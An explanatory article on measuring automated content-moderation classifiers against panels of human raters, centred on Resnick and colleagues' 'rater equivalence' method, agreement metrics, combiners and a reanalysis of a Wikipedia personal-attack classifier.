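# Human panels of lay and expert raters as baselines for automated content moderation and other judgement tasks

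## Moderators, classifiers and panels of raters

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and accounts may stay on an online platform. Large platforms divide this work between people and classifiers. A classifier is any automated system that assigns a label (such as "violates the policy") or a probability to an item, so the term covers both keyword filters and large language models. According to the digital rights group EFF, Facebook first publicly described using AI against extremist posts in 2017. Automation spread quickly in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators at work.

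Before a platform lets a classifier take over decisions from people, it needs to know how well those people were doing. Researchers measure this with panels of raters who label the same items independently. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier's "rater equivalence" as the number of raters in the smallest panel whose combined judgement scores as well as the classifier does. The approach suits any task on which competent people disagree, so studies of essay grading or medical diagnosis are also relevant to moderation.

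### From report to appeal

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, describes how the company reviews posts. A user report or a classifier flag creates what the company calls a job, which software places in a queue with others that share its language, region or suspected violation. A reviewer then clears the post, takes action against it or passes it to a colleague. The review can take a few seconds or many minutes. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) adds that each reviewer works through a queue individually and can send hard cases to subject matter experts. The common arrangement is therefore a single trained moderator who decides whether a post breaks a written policy.

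Classifiers can flag posts that nobody has reported and rank the queue for review. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) lists posts about terrorism or suicide, and violating posts that are spreading fast, among those reviewed first. In both flagging and ranking, a person still makes the decision, and a mistaken flag mainly wastes that person's time. But when a classifier removes posts by itself, a mistake stands until someone appeals. Automated decisions are already routine. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union in the second half of 2025 without human review, and Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reported that Meta has been replacing reviewers with AI systems.

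Users who disagree with a decision can usually appeal to the platform. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they appealed 165 million decisions in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users in the EU can also go to an outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, its expert staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which they could review the content. The figure was 52% for removals and 63% for posts the platform had left up. These percentages don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal the decisions they think are wrong.

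### Why "80% accurate" says little

Resnick and colleagues open with a company that wants to use a language model to find comments that violate its policies. The company trains a group of raters in those policies, treats their majority vote on each comment as the right answer, and finds that the model matches it 80% of the time. That doesn't necessarily mean the model isn't ready, because the raters did not always agree with one another. If 60% of them would remove a comment and 40% would keep it, any decision will conflict with at least 40% of them. It also seems worse to miss a comment that 90% of raters would remove than one that only 60% would, and a model with 80% accuracy could be making either kind of mistake.

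Moderators disagree fairly often. *Venire* (2024), a paper on a tool for disputed cases, cites two experiments in which moderators reviewed the same comments from large Reddit communities. They disagreed on 23% of the comments in one and 13% in the other. If 23% is the rate for a typical pair, a moderator's decisions match a colleague's 77% of the time, and a classifier that matched that moderator's decisions 80% of the time would do slightly better than the colleague.

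Evidence from live moderation is harder to interpret. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the actions belonged to cases in which moderators had acted against each other. Bots took part in 46% of these disputed actions, often by removing a comment for a keyword before a human restored it, so the 13.5% partly reflects crude filters. It may also understate human disagreement. The actions covered 3.7 million comments, so most comments received only one action, and nobody knows whether a second moderator would have agreed.

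Where a correct answer does exist, agreement with raters can still be a poor measure of accuracy. Resnick and colleagues imagine raters who correctly label 80% of violating items and 70% of acceptable ones, with equal numbers of each. A classifier that is right 99% of the time would match a single such rater on only 74% of items, and the majority vote of five raters on 88%. Agreement can also overstate accuracy. Suppose that 90% of the human labels are correct. A perfect classifier would then match 90% of the labels. A classifier that is right on only 80% of items would also match 90% if it repeated every human mistake and made an equal number of its own. Collecting more items with the same kind of label would not help to distinguish the two classifiers.

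### Two jobs for human labels

People's labels can be used to score a classifier and to represent the human process it would replace. The evaluation panel provides the labels used for scoring, while the benchmark panel is the group whose performance is compared with the classifier's. A combiner is a rule, such as a majority vote, that turns a panel's labels for each item into one answer.

An example from Resnick and colleagues shows the difference between an evaluation panel and a benchmark panel. Suppose that students currently grade each other's essays as pass or fail, and a university is considering software for the task. A professor grades 100 essays to provide a standard. The software matches the professor on 82 of them, and a typical student grader matches on 78. The professor is the evaluation panel, a panel of one, and the student is the benchmark panel. On this evidence the software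 is the better grader, even though 82% might look disappointing alone. Comparing the software directly with the student would measure how closely it imitates the student. Software that copied the student perfectly would reach 100% agreement, but it would also copy all 22 of the student's departures from the professor.

The reference labels and the human baseline labels have to come from different people, or at least from independent judgements. If a moderator's decisions were used as both, the moderator would score 100% by construction and no classifier could score higher.

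To estimate how many of its removals were correct, Meta has staff relabel a sample of removed content. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review an item, with a third as tiebreaker, which makes them a small evaluation panel. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares new AI systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a system only after it has consistently performed better than current methods. The experienced reviewers appear to supply the standard, while the current mix of ordinary reviewers and older automation is the benchmark a new system must beat.

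Scoring can itself be automated. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. If the AI that supplies the labels makes the same mistakes as the AI that enforces the policy, those mistakes will not show up in the measurement.

### Measures of error and agreement

A false positive in moderation is an acceptable post that a moderator or classifier treats as a violation. A false negative is a violation that the moderator or classifier misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts violate the policy, and a classifier removes 120 posts, of which 80 are violations. The classifier therefore makes 40 false positives and 20 false negatives. It classifies 940 posts correctly, an accuracy of 94%, but a system that never removed anything would reach 90%.

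Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was a mistake, while mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content. Neither figure includes violations that stayed up.

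Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If two moderators both remove 10 of 100 posts, both keep 80 and split on the other 10, they agree 90% of the time. Much of that could be luck, since two people who each keep most posts will often agree without reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

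If each of these moderators removes 15 posts in total, chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85², or about 0.75, and kappa is about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If instead both remove the same 45 posts, both keep another 45, and each removes a different five of the remaining ten, they still agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is only 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

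Krippendorff's alpha also works with several raters, even when some of them do not rate every item. It can weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 4 and 5 on a severity scale count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the average squared gap is 0.5 between two ratings of the same post and 2 between two ratings drawn at random from all posts, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

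Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores any constant difference between them. If raters give three posts severities of 1, 2 and 3, and a classifier gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the classifier rated every post two points higher than the raters did.

Some classifiers output a probability instead of a yes or no. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen violating post gets a higher output than a randomly chosen acceptable one. If two violating posts get 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable posts get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the violating post ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged.

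Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to each rater's label, and lower scores are better. If six out of ten raters call a post a violation, a classifier that outputs 0.6 scores 0.97, using logarithms to base 2. One that outputs 0.99 scores 2.67, because each of the four dissenting raters adds a large penalty. A classifier scores best when its probability matches the share of raters who call the post a violation, so the measure is useful where disagreement is normal.

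### How much raters agree

Resnick and colleagues collected agreement figures for public datasets in which more than one person labelled each item. Kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.94. Both extremes came from tasks with two possible labels and two or three raters per item, so neither the number of labels nor the size of the panel explains the gap. When 10 to 20 raters checked each Wikipedia comment for personal attacks, alpha was 0.45.

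Other moderation tasks give similar values. In the Reddit experiment with 23% disagreement, Fleiss' kappa was 0.46. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), the same annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, both by Facebook's written policy and by their own opinion. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 under the policy and 0.37 for personal opinion. A written rule seems to increase agreement, though much disagreement remains.

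One person's labels are not a substitute for the truth, even when kappa is high. Resnick and colleagues calculated another hypothetical case in which raters agreed with a kappa of 0.82, which many researchers would consider good. In that case, a classifier that was right 99% of the time matched a single rater on only 94% of items.

### Lay raters, trained moderators and experts

A lay rater has no professional training in the task; the usual example is a crowd worker who labels posts for a small fee. An expert rater has such training, as a fact-checker does for news or a policy specialist does for a platform's rules. Trained moderators fall in between, since they have learned one platform's policies but may know little about the subject of a post. The categories depend on the task, so a physician is an expert when rating medical scans but a lay rater when rating hate speech.

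A group of lay raters can come close to an expert's labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German-speaking crowd workers labelled TikTok content for hate speech, and one expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. Pairs of crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.47. The expert's average kappa was 0.65 with individual workers and 0.73 with their majority vote (88.3% raw agreement). This is decent evidence that voting cancels some individual error, but with only one expert, the study can't show how much experts would have disagreed with each other.

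Lay raters and experts can also differ in a consistent direction. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study by Waseem in which amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups were trained. Where that holds, a classifier will tend to have more false negatives when scored against amateur labels than against expert ones.

Differences among lay raters also affect moderation. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed removal judgements by 16,221 US respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, the predicted probability of wanting removal was 0.30 for men and 0.33 for women, and it reached 0.39 for Asian respondents. They also simulated teams of 20 moderators, with one randomly chosen member deciding each comment. As the share of men rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in the toxicity that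 women perceived fell from 22.5% to 12%. The pattern persisted when a majority of five decided, so adding more people from a skewed pool would not remove the skew. However, the respondents gave their own views, and training in a common policy might narrow these gaps.

Experience is harder to assess. In the Reddit logs, human moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the moderator they reversed. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced peers. That may be right, but they counted the last action in each case as correct, and senior moderators may simply have had the authority to act last.

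Training reviewers can also change a measurement even when the posts stay much the same. The measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which altered how people labelled the samples. A classifier's score against those reviewers' labels could shift for the same reason.

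## How to count the raters a classifier is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues published the first version of the method for computing rater equivalence in *Survey Equivalence* (2021), which they have since revised and retitled *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. The method requires a set of items that several people have labelled independently, plus the classifier's output for each item. A computer can simulate panels of different sizes by drawing on these labels, so nobody has to convene a panel.

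### From labels to a power curve

Suppose that ten people have each decided whether the same 1,000 posts break a policy. The procedure is then:

1. Set one person's labels aside. This held-out rater serves as the evaluation panel.
2. Pick some of the other nine people, say three, to serve as the benchmark panel.
3. Combine the three labels for each post into one answer, for example by majority vote.
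4. Score the panel's answers against the held-out rater's labels, and score the classifier's outputs against the same labels.
5. Repeat with other held-out raters and other panels of three, and average the scores.
6. Do the same for every panel size from zero to nine.

The power curve plots the panels' average score against their size. The classifier's average score is a horizontal line on the same graph, and the classifier's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve first reaches that line. A panel of zero people has no labels to combine, so it gives every post the same default answer, such as the more common label in the dataset.

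The crossing usually falls between two whole numbers. If the classifier scores better than k people but worse than k + 1, the authors draw a straight line between the two panel scores:

rater equivalence = k + (classifier's score − score of k people) / (score of k + 1 people − score of k people)

A fractional result describes a panel whose size varies from item to item. A classifier worth 4.77 people does as well as a panel in which five people label 77% of the items and four label the rest, and one worth 0.4 people does as well as asking one person about 40% of the items and giving the default answer for the others.

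The number of labels per item limits the panel sizes the curve can cover. With ten labels and one held out, the largest possible panel has nine people. If the classifier scores higher than that panel, the result is "at least 9". The true value could be ten, fifty, or infinite if no panel of any size would match the classifier's score.

The panel and the classifier need to be scored against the same target. Resnick and colleagues warn against comparing how often a classifier agrees with a majority vote to how often one person agrees with another. A majority vote contains less individual variation than a single label, so people would match it more often too, but this comparison gives only the classifier the easier target.

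The benchmark panel can come from a different population than the held-out rater. The authors' software library, surveyequivalence, can draw one power curve for experts and another for amateurs, with an expert as the held-out rater in both cases. If ten amateurs predict that expert's labels as well as two other experts do, ten amateurs are worth two experts. The authors use an expert as the reference because they presume expert labels are good, though still fallible.

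### A worked example

Resnick and colleagues define an item's response state as the share of the rater population that would give it each label. With two possible labels, one number is enough. A post has a response state of 0.9 if 90% of raters would remove it and 10% would keep it.

On a hypothetical platform, half the posts have a response state of 0.9 and the other half have a response state of 0.2. The score is percent agreement with a randomly chosen held-out rater. Panels decide by majority vote and break ties with a coin toss.

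| People in the panel | Agreement on posts that 90% would remove | Agreement on posts that 20% would remove | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.878 | 0.738 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.765 | 0.829 |
| 7 | 0.898 | 0.780 | 0.839 |
| 9 | 0.899 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.850 |

On a post that 90% of raters would remove, one rater agrees with the held-out rater with probability 0.82, which is the chance that both would remove it (0.9 × 0.9) plus the chance that both would keep it (0.1 × 0.1). Adding a second rater doesn't improve agreement. If the two give the same label, the second changes nothing, and if they differ, a coin flip picks between them, which on average is no better than using the first rater's label. For the same reason, four raters do no better than three.

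A panel of three improves on a single rater because it gives the more popular answer more reliably. At least two of the three vote to remove a 0.9 post with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The benefit shrinks as the panel grows, and the average can never exceed 0.85. Even a panel of thousands, which would always give the more popular answer, would disagree with 10% of raters on one kind of post and 20% on the other.

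A classifier could score 0.79 by giving the more popular answer on about 91% of the posts of each kind. That is higher than the score for two people (0.75) and lower than the score for three (0.808), so its rater equivalence is 2 + (0.79 − 0.75) / (0.808 − 0.75), or about 2.7. An agreement rate of 79% is better than it may sound, because nothing could score above 85% on these posts and a single person scores 75%.

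If the platform had only six labels per post, the power curve would stop at five people. A classifier that scored 0.84 would then get a rater equivalence of "at least 5", although its true value is about 8.2. One that scored 0.85 would have an infinite rater equivalence.

The method covers only panels in which the same number of people judge every item, without discussion. Many teams instead ask two people first and call in a third only if they disagree, as Meta does when it relabels removed posts. This gives exactly the same answers as a majority of three. In this example the first two people disagree on a quarter of the posts, so the platform would need only 2.25 labels per post on average to score 0.808. The classifier "worth 2.7 people" would therefore score lower than a process that used fewer than 2.7 labels per post.

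Rater equivalence is still easier to interpret than the raw score when posts vary in difficulty. *Survey Equivalence* describes a classifier that is exactly as good as one person at giving the most common answer, both on easy items, where 95% of raters agree, and on hard items, where they split 60–40. Its rater equivalence is 1 on both, but if it behaves like a randomly chosen person, its agreement with a held-out rater will be about 0.91 on the easy items and 0.52 on the hard ones.

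### Scoring against one rater at a time

Using a single held-out rater goes against the common practice of collecting three, five or ten labels for each item and treating the majority vote as the right answer. According to Resnick and colleagues, whether treating the majority vote this way is justified depends on two properties of the task, which they call objectivity and equanimity.

A task is objective if each item has a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the raters think. Detecting a tumour is objective in this sense, but rating a joke is not, because raters can't be mistaken about whether they find it funny. Moderation can be understood either way. Suppose 90% of raters would remove one post and 60% would remove another. If the written policy settles every case, both posts may be violations, and the second is harder to recognise. If the policy gives only general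 guidance, the first post is more of a violation than the second, and the raters who would keep the second have not made an error.

Researchers can partly test which description fits. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical model of labelling error that includes a diagnostic for whether a task has one shared truth or a separate truth for each person. They applied it to a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but it has yet to be tested on moderation.

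Equanimity means that a mistake does the same harm however obvious the right answer was. For a patient, a missed tumour is equally bad whether or not most radiologists would have spotted it. For the hospital, missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught may be worse, because it could bring a lawsuit. A platform often faces a similar risk. Even if its policy has a right answer for every post, leaving up an obvious threat may damage its reputation more than misjudging a borderline insult.

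If a task lacks objectivity, the paper measures a classifier's usefulness by how often a randomly chosen person would agree with it. The paper recommends the same measure for tasks that have objectivity but lack equanimity, though only as a practical choice, because the measure gives more weight to obvious items and is easy to compute. Other formulas could do the same. If a task has both properties, only how often the classifier is right matters, so the evaluator should score it against the ground truth.

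Under this measure, scoring a classifier against one randomly chosen rater per item gives the correct score on average, whereas a majority vote overstates support for the more popular label. Suppose every post has a response state of 0.6 and a classifier removes them all. It will agree with individual raters 60% of the time, but with the majority of three raters 65% of the time and with the majority of a very large panel nearly always. Extra raters are still useful, because an evaluator can make the estimate more precise by scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results.

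The distortion can also change which of two classifiers looks better. In the paper's counterexample, 35% of items have a response state of 0.9 and the rest have 0.3. One classifier labels every item positive, which in moderation would mean removing everything, and the other labels every item negative and so removes nothing. Against a single random rater, the first scores 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the second scores 0.49.

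The order reverses when the classifiers are scored against the majority vote of three raters. The chance of a positive label rises from 0.9 to 0.972 on the first group of items but falls from 0.3 to 0.216 on the second, so the always-positive classifier scores 0.481 and the always-negative one 0.519. The gap grows with larger panels, towards 0.35 against 0.65. The majority vote discards the labels of the 30% of people who would call the second group positive, and those labels had given the always-positive classifier its lead.

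The example is mathematically valid, but few platforms would want the winning classifier, which scores 0.51 by removing everything, including the 65% of posts that most people would keep. Percent agreement counts a wrongful removal and a missed violation as equally bad. A platform that considers one error worse can choose a scoring function that weights them differently and still score against one rater at a time.

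### The case for majorities

The usual argument for combining labels is that it removes noise. People get tired, misread posts and click the wrong button, and a majority vote or an average cancels some of these errors. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in several languages, three language models and three people rated the same 300 outputs. The correlation between a single model's ratings and a single person's averaged about 0.65, while the correlation between the models' average and the people's average was 0.78. The paper concludes that averaging cancels individual noise, so the models' average score can stand in for human consensus.

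That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to predict consensus. *Survey Equivalence* argues that scoring against a majority vote mainly tests whether a classifier can identify the most popular answer. Such scoring rewards a classifier for distinguishing an item that 51% of raters would label positive from one that 49% would, although opinion on the two is almost identical. It gives much less credit for distinguishing 51% from 98%. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* makes a similar point with two comments that have the same most popular label, though raters lean much more clearly towards "toxic" on one. A platform could use that difference to decide whether to give a post a second look or remove it immediately.

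Accidental labels are a problem for the single-rater approach. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that if careless clicks change the distribution of labels, one label no longer gives an unbiased estimate of what people really think, but they add that this would affect rater equivalence only if it changed the order of the scores. The form of the question can also distort labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that raters sometimes consider more than one answer reasonable but have to choose one. If a moderator thinks a post could defensibly stay up or come down, a forced choice records only one of those opinions, and holding out one rater at a time can't recover the other.

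The choice of target often affects rater equivalence less than it affects raw scores, because it changes the panels' scores as well as the classifier's. In the worked example, one classifier gives the more popular answer on 91% of posts. Making that answer the target raises the classifier's score from 0.79 to 0.91, but it also raises a single person's score from 0.75 to 0.85, so the rater equivalence rises only from 2.7 to 2.8.

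*Survey Equivalence* proves an exact version of this for a special case. If there are only two response states, one for each label, and the scoring function is determinant mutual information, the rater equivalence is the same whether the target is one rater or the majority of several. This function puts the classifier's outputs and the raters' labels in a two-by-two frequency table and takes the table's determinant. Changing the target multiplies every score by the same factor, so the crossing point does not move. The result does not extend to real posts, which have many different response states.

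Some researchers who use rater equivalence try to predict an average rating instead of one person's rating. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) measured how well small groups of participants predicted the average rating of everyone outside the group. Ratings from the language model GPT-5 predicted that average about as well as ratings from two people. The equivalent number of people could be different for predicting one person's rating.

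Holding out a single rater is also more practical. With ten labels per item, it leaves enough to simulate panels of up to nine. Holding out five would limit the power curve to panels of five, so the result for a strong classifier would more often be an uninformative "at least 5".

### When a correct answer exists but nobody has it

The hardest case is a task that has both objectivity and equanimity but no ground truth labels. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size is guaranteed to work for such a task. Any finite panel will sometimes be wrong, so an 80% score against it doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. A company that required 80% for deployment would not know how accurate the classifier had to be.

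Larger panels usually bring the score closer to the truth, but they can still rank two classifiers in the wrong order. In one of the paper's examples, 20% of items have a response state of 0.96, 40% have 0.1 and 40% have 0.54, and the more popular label is always correct. One classifier is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. The better classifier scores slightly higher against a single rater (0.6152 to 0.6144) but slightly lower against the majority of three raters (0.6314 to 0.6331).

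This happens because three people are quite reliable on the clear items but little better than a coin toss on items with a response state of 0.54. The worse classifier is stronger on the items with a response state of 0.1, so it benefits first. Extending the calculation shows that a majority of five still gives the wrong order and a majority of seven gives the right one. The example shows that three raters aren't always better than one, but it isn't evidence that one is generally better, because it was constructed for the purpose and the measured differences are tiny. A second example, which uses cross-entropy, produces a reversal only when one classifier's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9% and 96.1%.

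In these examples, a large enough panel would get every item right, because most raters judge each item correctly. If most raters make the same mistake on an item, adding more raters won't correct it.

Resnick and colleagues consider the problem uncommon because it arises only when a task combines objectivity, equanimity and missing ground truth. Many objective answers become available later; for example, a biopsy can confirm a tumour and an investigation can confirm a fraud. They therefore advise managers to obtain the truth for at least a sample of items. Moderation has no comparable test, but a platform that considers its policy decisive could ask the people who wrote it to rule on a few hundred posts.

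Such rulings are expensive, so supplementing them with cheaper labels would help. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents a statistical model that combines a small number of expert labels with many crowd labels to estimate how well a classifier performs. This reduces the cost of using experts as the standard, but it still depends on the experts being right.

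### How a poor combiner flatters the classifier

A power curve depends on how well the combiner uses the panel's labels. If the combiner wastes information, every panel scores lower than it should, and the curve reaches the classifier's score at a larger panel size, which overstates how many raters the classifier is worth.

Even a tie-breaking rule can change how many people a classifier is worth. In the worked example, two people disagree with probability 0.32 on a post that 20% of raters would remove, and with probability 0.18 on one that 90% would remove, so a post they disagree on is more likely to be the first kind. They would score 0.762 if they kept every such post, compared with 0.750 if they tossed a coin. If they kept them, the classifier that scored 0.79 would be worth 2.6 people instead of 2.7.

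The effect is much larger when panels have to output probabilities. The simplest way to turn labels into a probability is the frequency combiner, which outputs the share of panel members who chose each label. If the panel is one person who would remove the post, the combiner outputs a 100% probability of removal. Cross-entropy penalises such confidence heavily whenever the held-out rater disagrees, and an output of exactly 0 or 100% could make the penalty infinite, so the authors move these outputs to 2% and 98%. Even then, a one-person panel in the worked example would have a cross-entropy of 1.43, which is worse than the 1.00 from answering 50% for every post without asking any raters.

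Resnick and colleagues propose the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner to avoid this. It uses the other items in the dataset to estimate how likely each label is to come next, given the labels an item already has. For example, suppose other posts with two votes to remove and one to keep received another vote to remove 90% of the time. The combiner then outputs 0.9 for a new post with the same three votes. It is anonymous because it ignores who gave which label, and Bayesian because it starts from how common each label is overall and updates that estimate with each vote.

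In the worked example, 55% of all labels are "remove", so the combiner would output about 0.55 for a post without any labels. One vote to remove makes it 82% likely that the post is the kind that 90% of people would remove. The chance that the next person would also remove it is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77. After one vote to keep, the chance is 0.28. With these outputs, a single person's cross-entropy is 0.81, better than both the frequency combiner and the constant 50%.

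In practice nobody knows the response states, so the algorithm works from label counts. To predict the next label after a sequence of labels, it computes how likely each of the other posts would be to produce that sequence. Suppose a post has nine labels, seven to keep and two to remove. The probability of drawing five of them in the order remove, keep, remove, keep, keep is (2 × 7 × 1 × 6 × 5) / (9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5), or 1 in 36. The algorithm averages this probability over all the other posts. It then does the same for the sequence with one more "remove" at the end, and divides the second average by the first to get the probability that the next label is "remove". It leaves out the post it is predicting so that the post's remaining labels can't affect the prediction.

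Given enough items, no other way of combining anonymous labels can give a better expected cross-entropy than the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner. The same holds for any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score. The combiner therefore produces the lowest rater equivalence, which is the relevant figure for judging whether people could do better than the classifier if the platform used their judgements well.

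One test of the combiners used 1,000 simulated items, each with ten labels showing whether people preferred a picture of a cat or a dog. Under cross-entropy, the same simulated classifier was worth 1.96 people with the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner and 6.32 with the frequency combiner. It was worth 4.31 with majority votes and percent agreement, but that changes the scoring function as well as the combiner. The number of people a classifier is worth therefore means little unless the combiner and scoring function are reported with it.

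The Anonymous Bayesian Combiner doesn't use raters' identities, so it can't give more weight to the more reliable ones. A platform that knows which of its moderators are more reliable could do this, which might raise the power curve further and make the classifier worth fewer people than it is under that combiner.

### Why large values are unstable

A small error in a classifier's measured score can change its rater equivalence a lot where the power curve is nearly flat. In the worked example, the classifier at 0.79 is on a steep part of the curve, so an error of up to 0.01 in either direction would put its rater equivalence between 2.5 and 2.9. A classifier with a true score of 0.835 is worth 6.6 raters, but the curve is flatter there, and the same error would give anything from 4.8 to 10.5.

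The error is also asymmetric. An overestimate of 0.01 adds almost four people, while an underestimate of the same size subtracts fewer than two, so the average estimate across many datasets would be too high. Resnick and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of items grows, if the curve keeps rising and the true value lies within the range the labels can cover.

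Majority voting creates another flat stretch, between one person and two. A classifier that scores 0.750 in the worked example is worth one person, and one that scores 0.751 is worth slightly more than two. To tell whether a classifier beats a single moderator, it is therefore better to compare their scores directly than to rely on the rater equivalence.

The uncertainty estimates come from bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recomputing the rater equivalence, 500 times in all. For the simulated classifier worth 4.31 people, 95% of the results fell between 2.88 and 4.81. For the estimate of 1.96 people, the range was 1.63 to 2.54. These ranges account for chance in which items were included, but not in which raters were, because most datasets have too few raters to resample. They would therefore not show whether the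 ten people who labelled the posts were unusually strict.

More labels per item would extend the curve, and more items would make each point on it more precise, but on a fixed budget, collecting more of one means collecting fewer of the other. Google Research notes that the cost of extra labels is one reason so few studies have examined the effects of ignoring disagreement. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few to test differences reliably with many common metrics. The paper did not study rater equivalence, but a platform with three labels per post should not expect a precise estimate of it. Its power curve would also end at two people.

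## Three early classifiers measured against panels

Resnick and colleagues tried their method on three systems that researchers had studied between 2016 and 2018: a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia, a classifier for the credibility of news on Twitter, and the vote totals on Reddit. All three came before modern language models, but each dataset had enough labels per item to draw a power curve.

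### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wanted to know how common personal attacks were on the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to each other. The English pages held 63 million comments, too many for people to label. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowd workers to label 115,737 of the comments, with at least ten workers for each, and trained a classifier to label the rest. Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, so the team gave the classifier more examples by adding comments from users Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. Of those comments, 17% were attacks.

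The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, based on short strings of characters. It ignored the author and the rest of the conversation. The team found that the model worked better when trained on the share of workers who saw an attack than on their majority vote. It was even slightly better at predicting the majority vote.

To find out how many workers the classifier could replace, the team collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 comments. Half the comments came from the random sample and half from the blocked users. Ten labels per comment formed the evaluation panel, and between one and ten of the others formed the benchmark panel, whose labels were averaged. AUC measured how well the classifier and the benchmark panel each predicted the evaluation panel's majority vote. Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers, measured how well each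 predicted the share of the evaluation panel that saw an attack. The table shows both measures multiplied by 100.

| Source of the output | AUC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 88.5 | 53.6 |
| 3 people | 95.5 | 64.8 |
| 5 people | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| 10 people | 98.5 | 71.1 |
| Classifier | 97.2 | 66.0 |

Wulczyn and colleagues concluded that the classifier was as good as three workers, but their results support a slightly higher number. Linear interpolation between the scores for three and five workers puts the classifier at about 3.7 workers on Spearman correlation, and its AUC matched that of five workers.

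Resnick and colleagues reanalysed 2,000 of the comments, drawn at random from 23,179 that each had 10 to 20 labels. They combined the raters' labels with the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner and scored predictions by cross-entropy. The classifier's original outputs scored as well as a panel of 4.24 people, and calibration raised that to 7.63.

Calibration means adjusting a classifier's outputs to match observed frequencies. If raters see an attack in 15% of the cases where the classifier outputs 0.3, calibration replaces 0.3 with 0.15. The method used here never reverses the order of two outputs, so it had little effect on AUC, but it improved the cross-entropy enough to increase the size of the equivalent panel by more than three people. The calibrated figure is arguably fairer, because the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner also uses the dataset to turn a panel's votes into realistic probabilities.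 A platform would need labelled examples from its own traffic to make the same adjustment. The estimates have wide confidence intervals because the power curve is nearly flat at these panel sizes.

Resnick and colleagues give two reasons why 7.63 is higher than the original estimate. First, they scored the classifier against one rater at a time using cross-entropy, which rewards outputs that match the share of workers who see an attack, and the classifier had learned to predict that share. Second, the original test included extra comments from blocked users, while the reanalysis sampled uniformly from the released data.

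It is unclear whether the change of sample helped the classifier. Blocked users supplied about two-thirds of the full set of labelled comments, compared with half of those in the original test. If the 23,179 comments had the same mix as the full set, the newer sample contained more attacks than the older one. The scoring function also changed, from AUC and Spearman correlation to cross-entropy, and the published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

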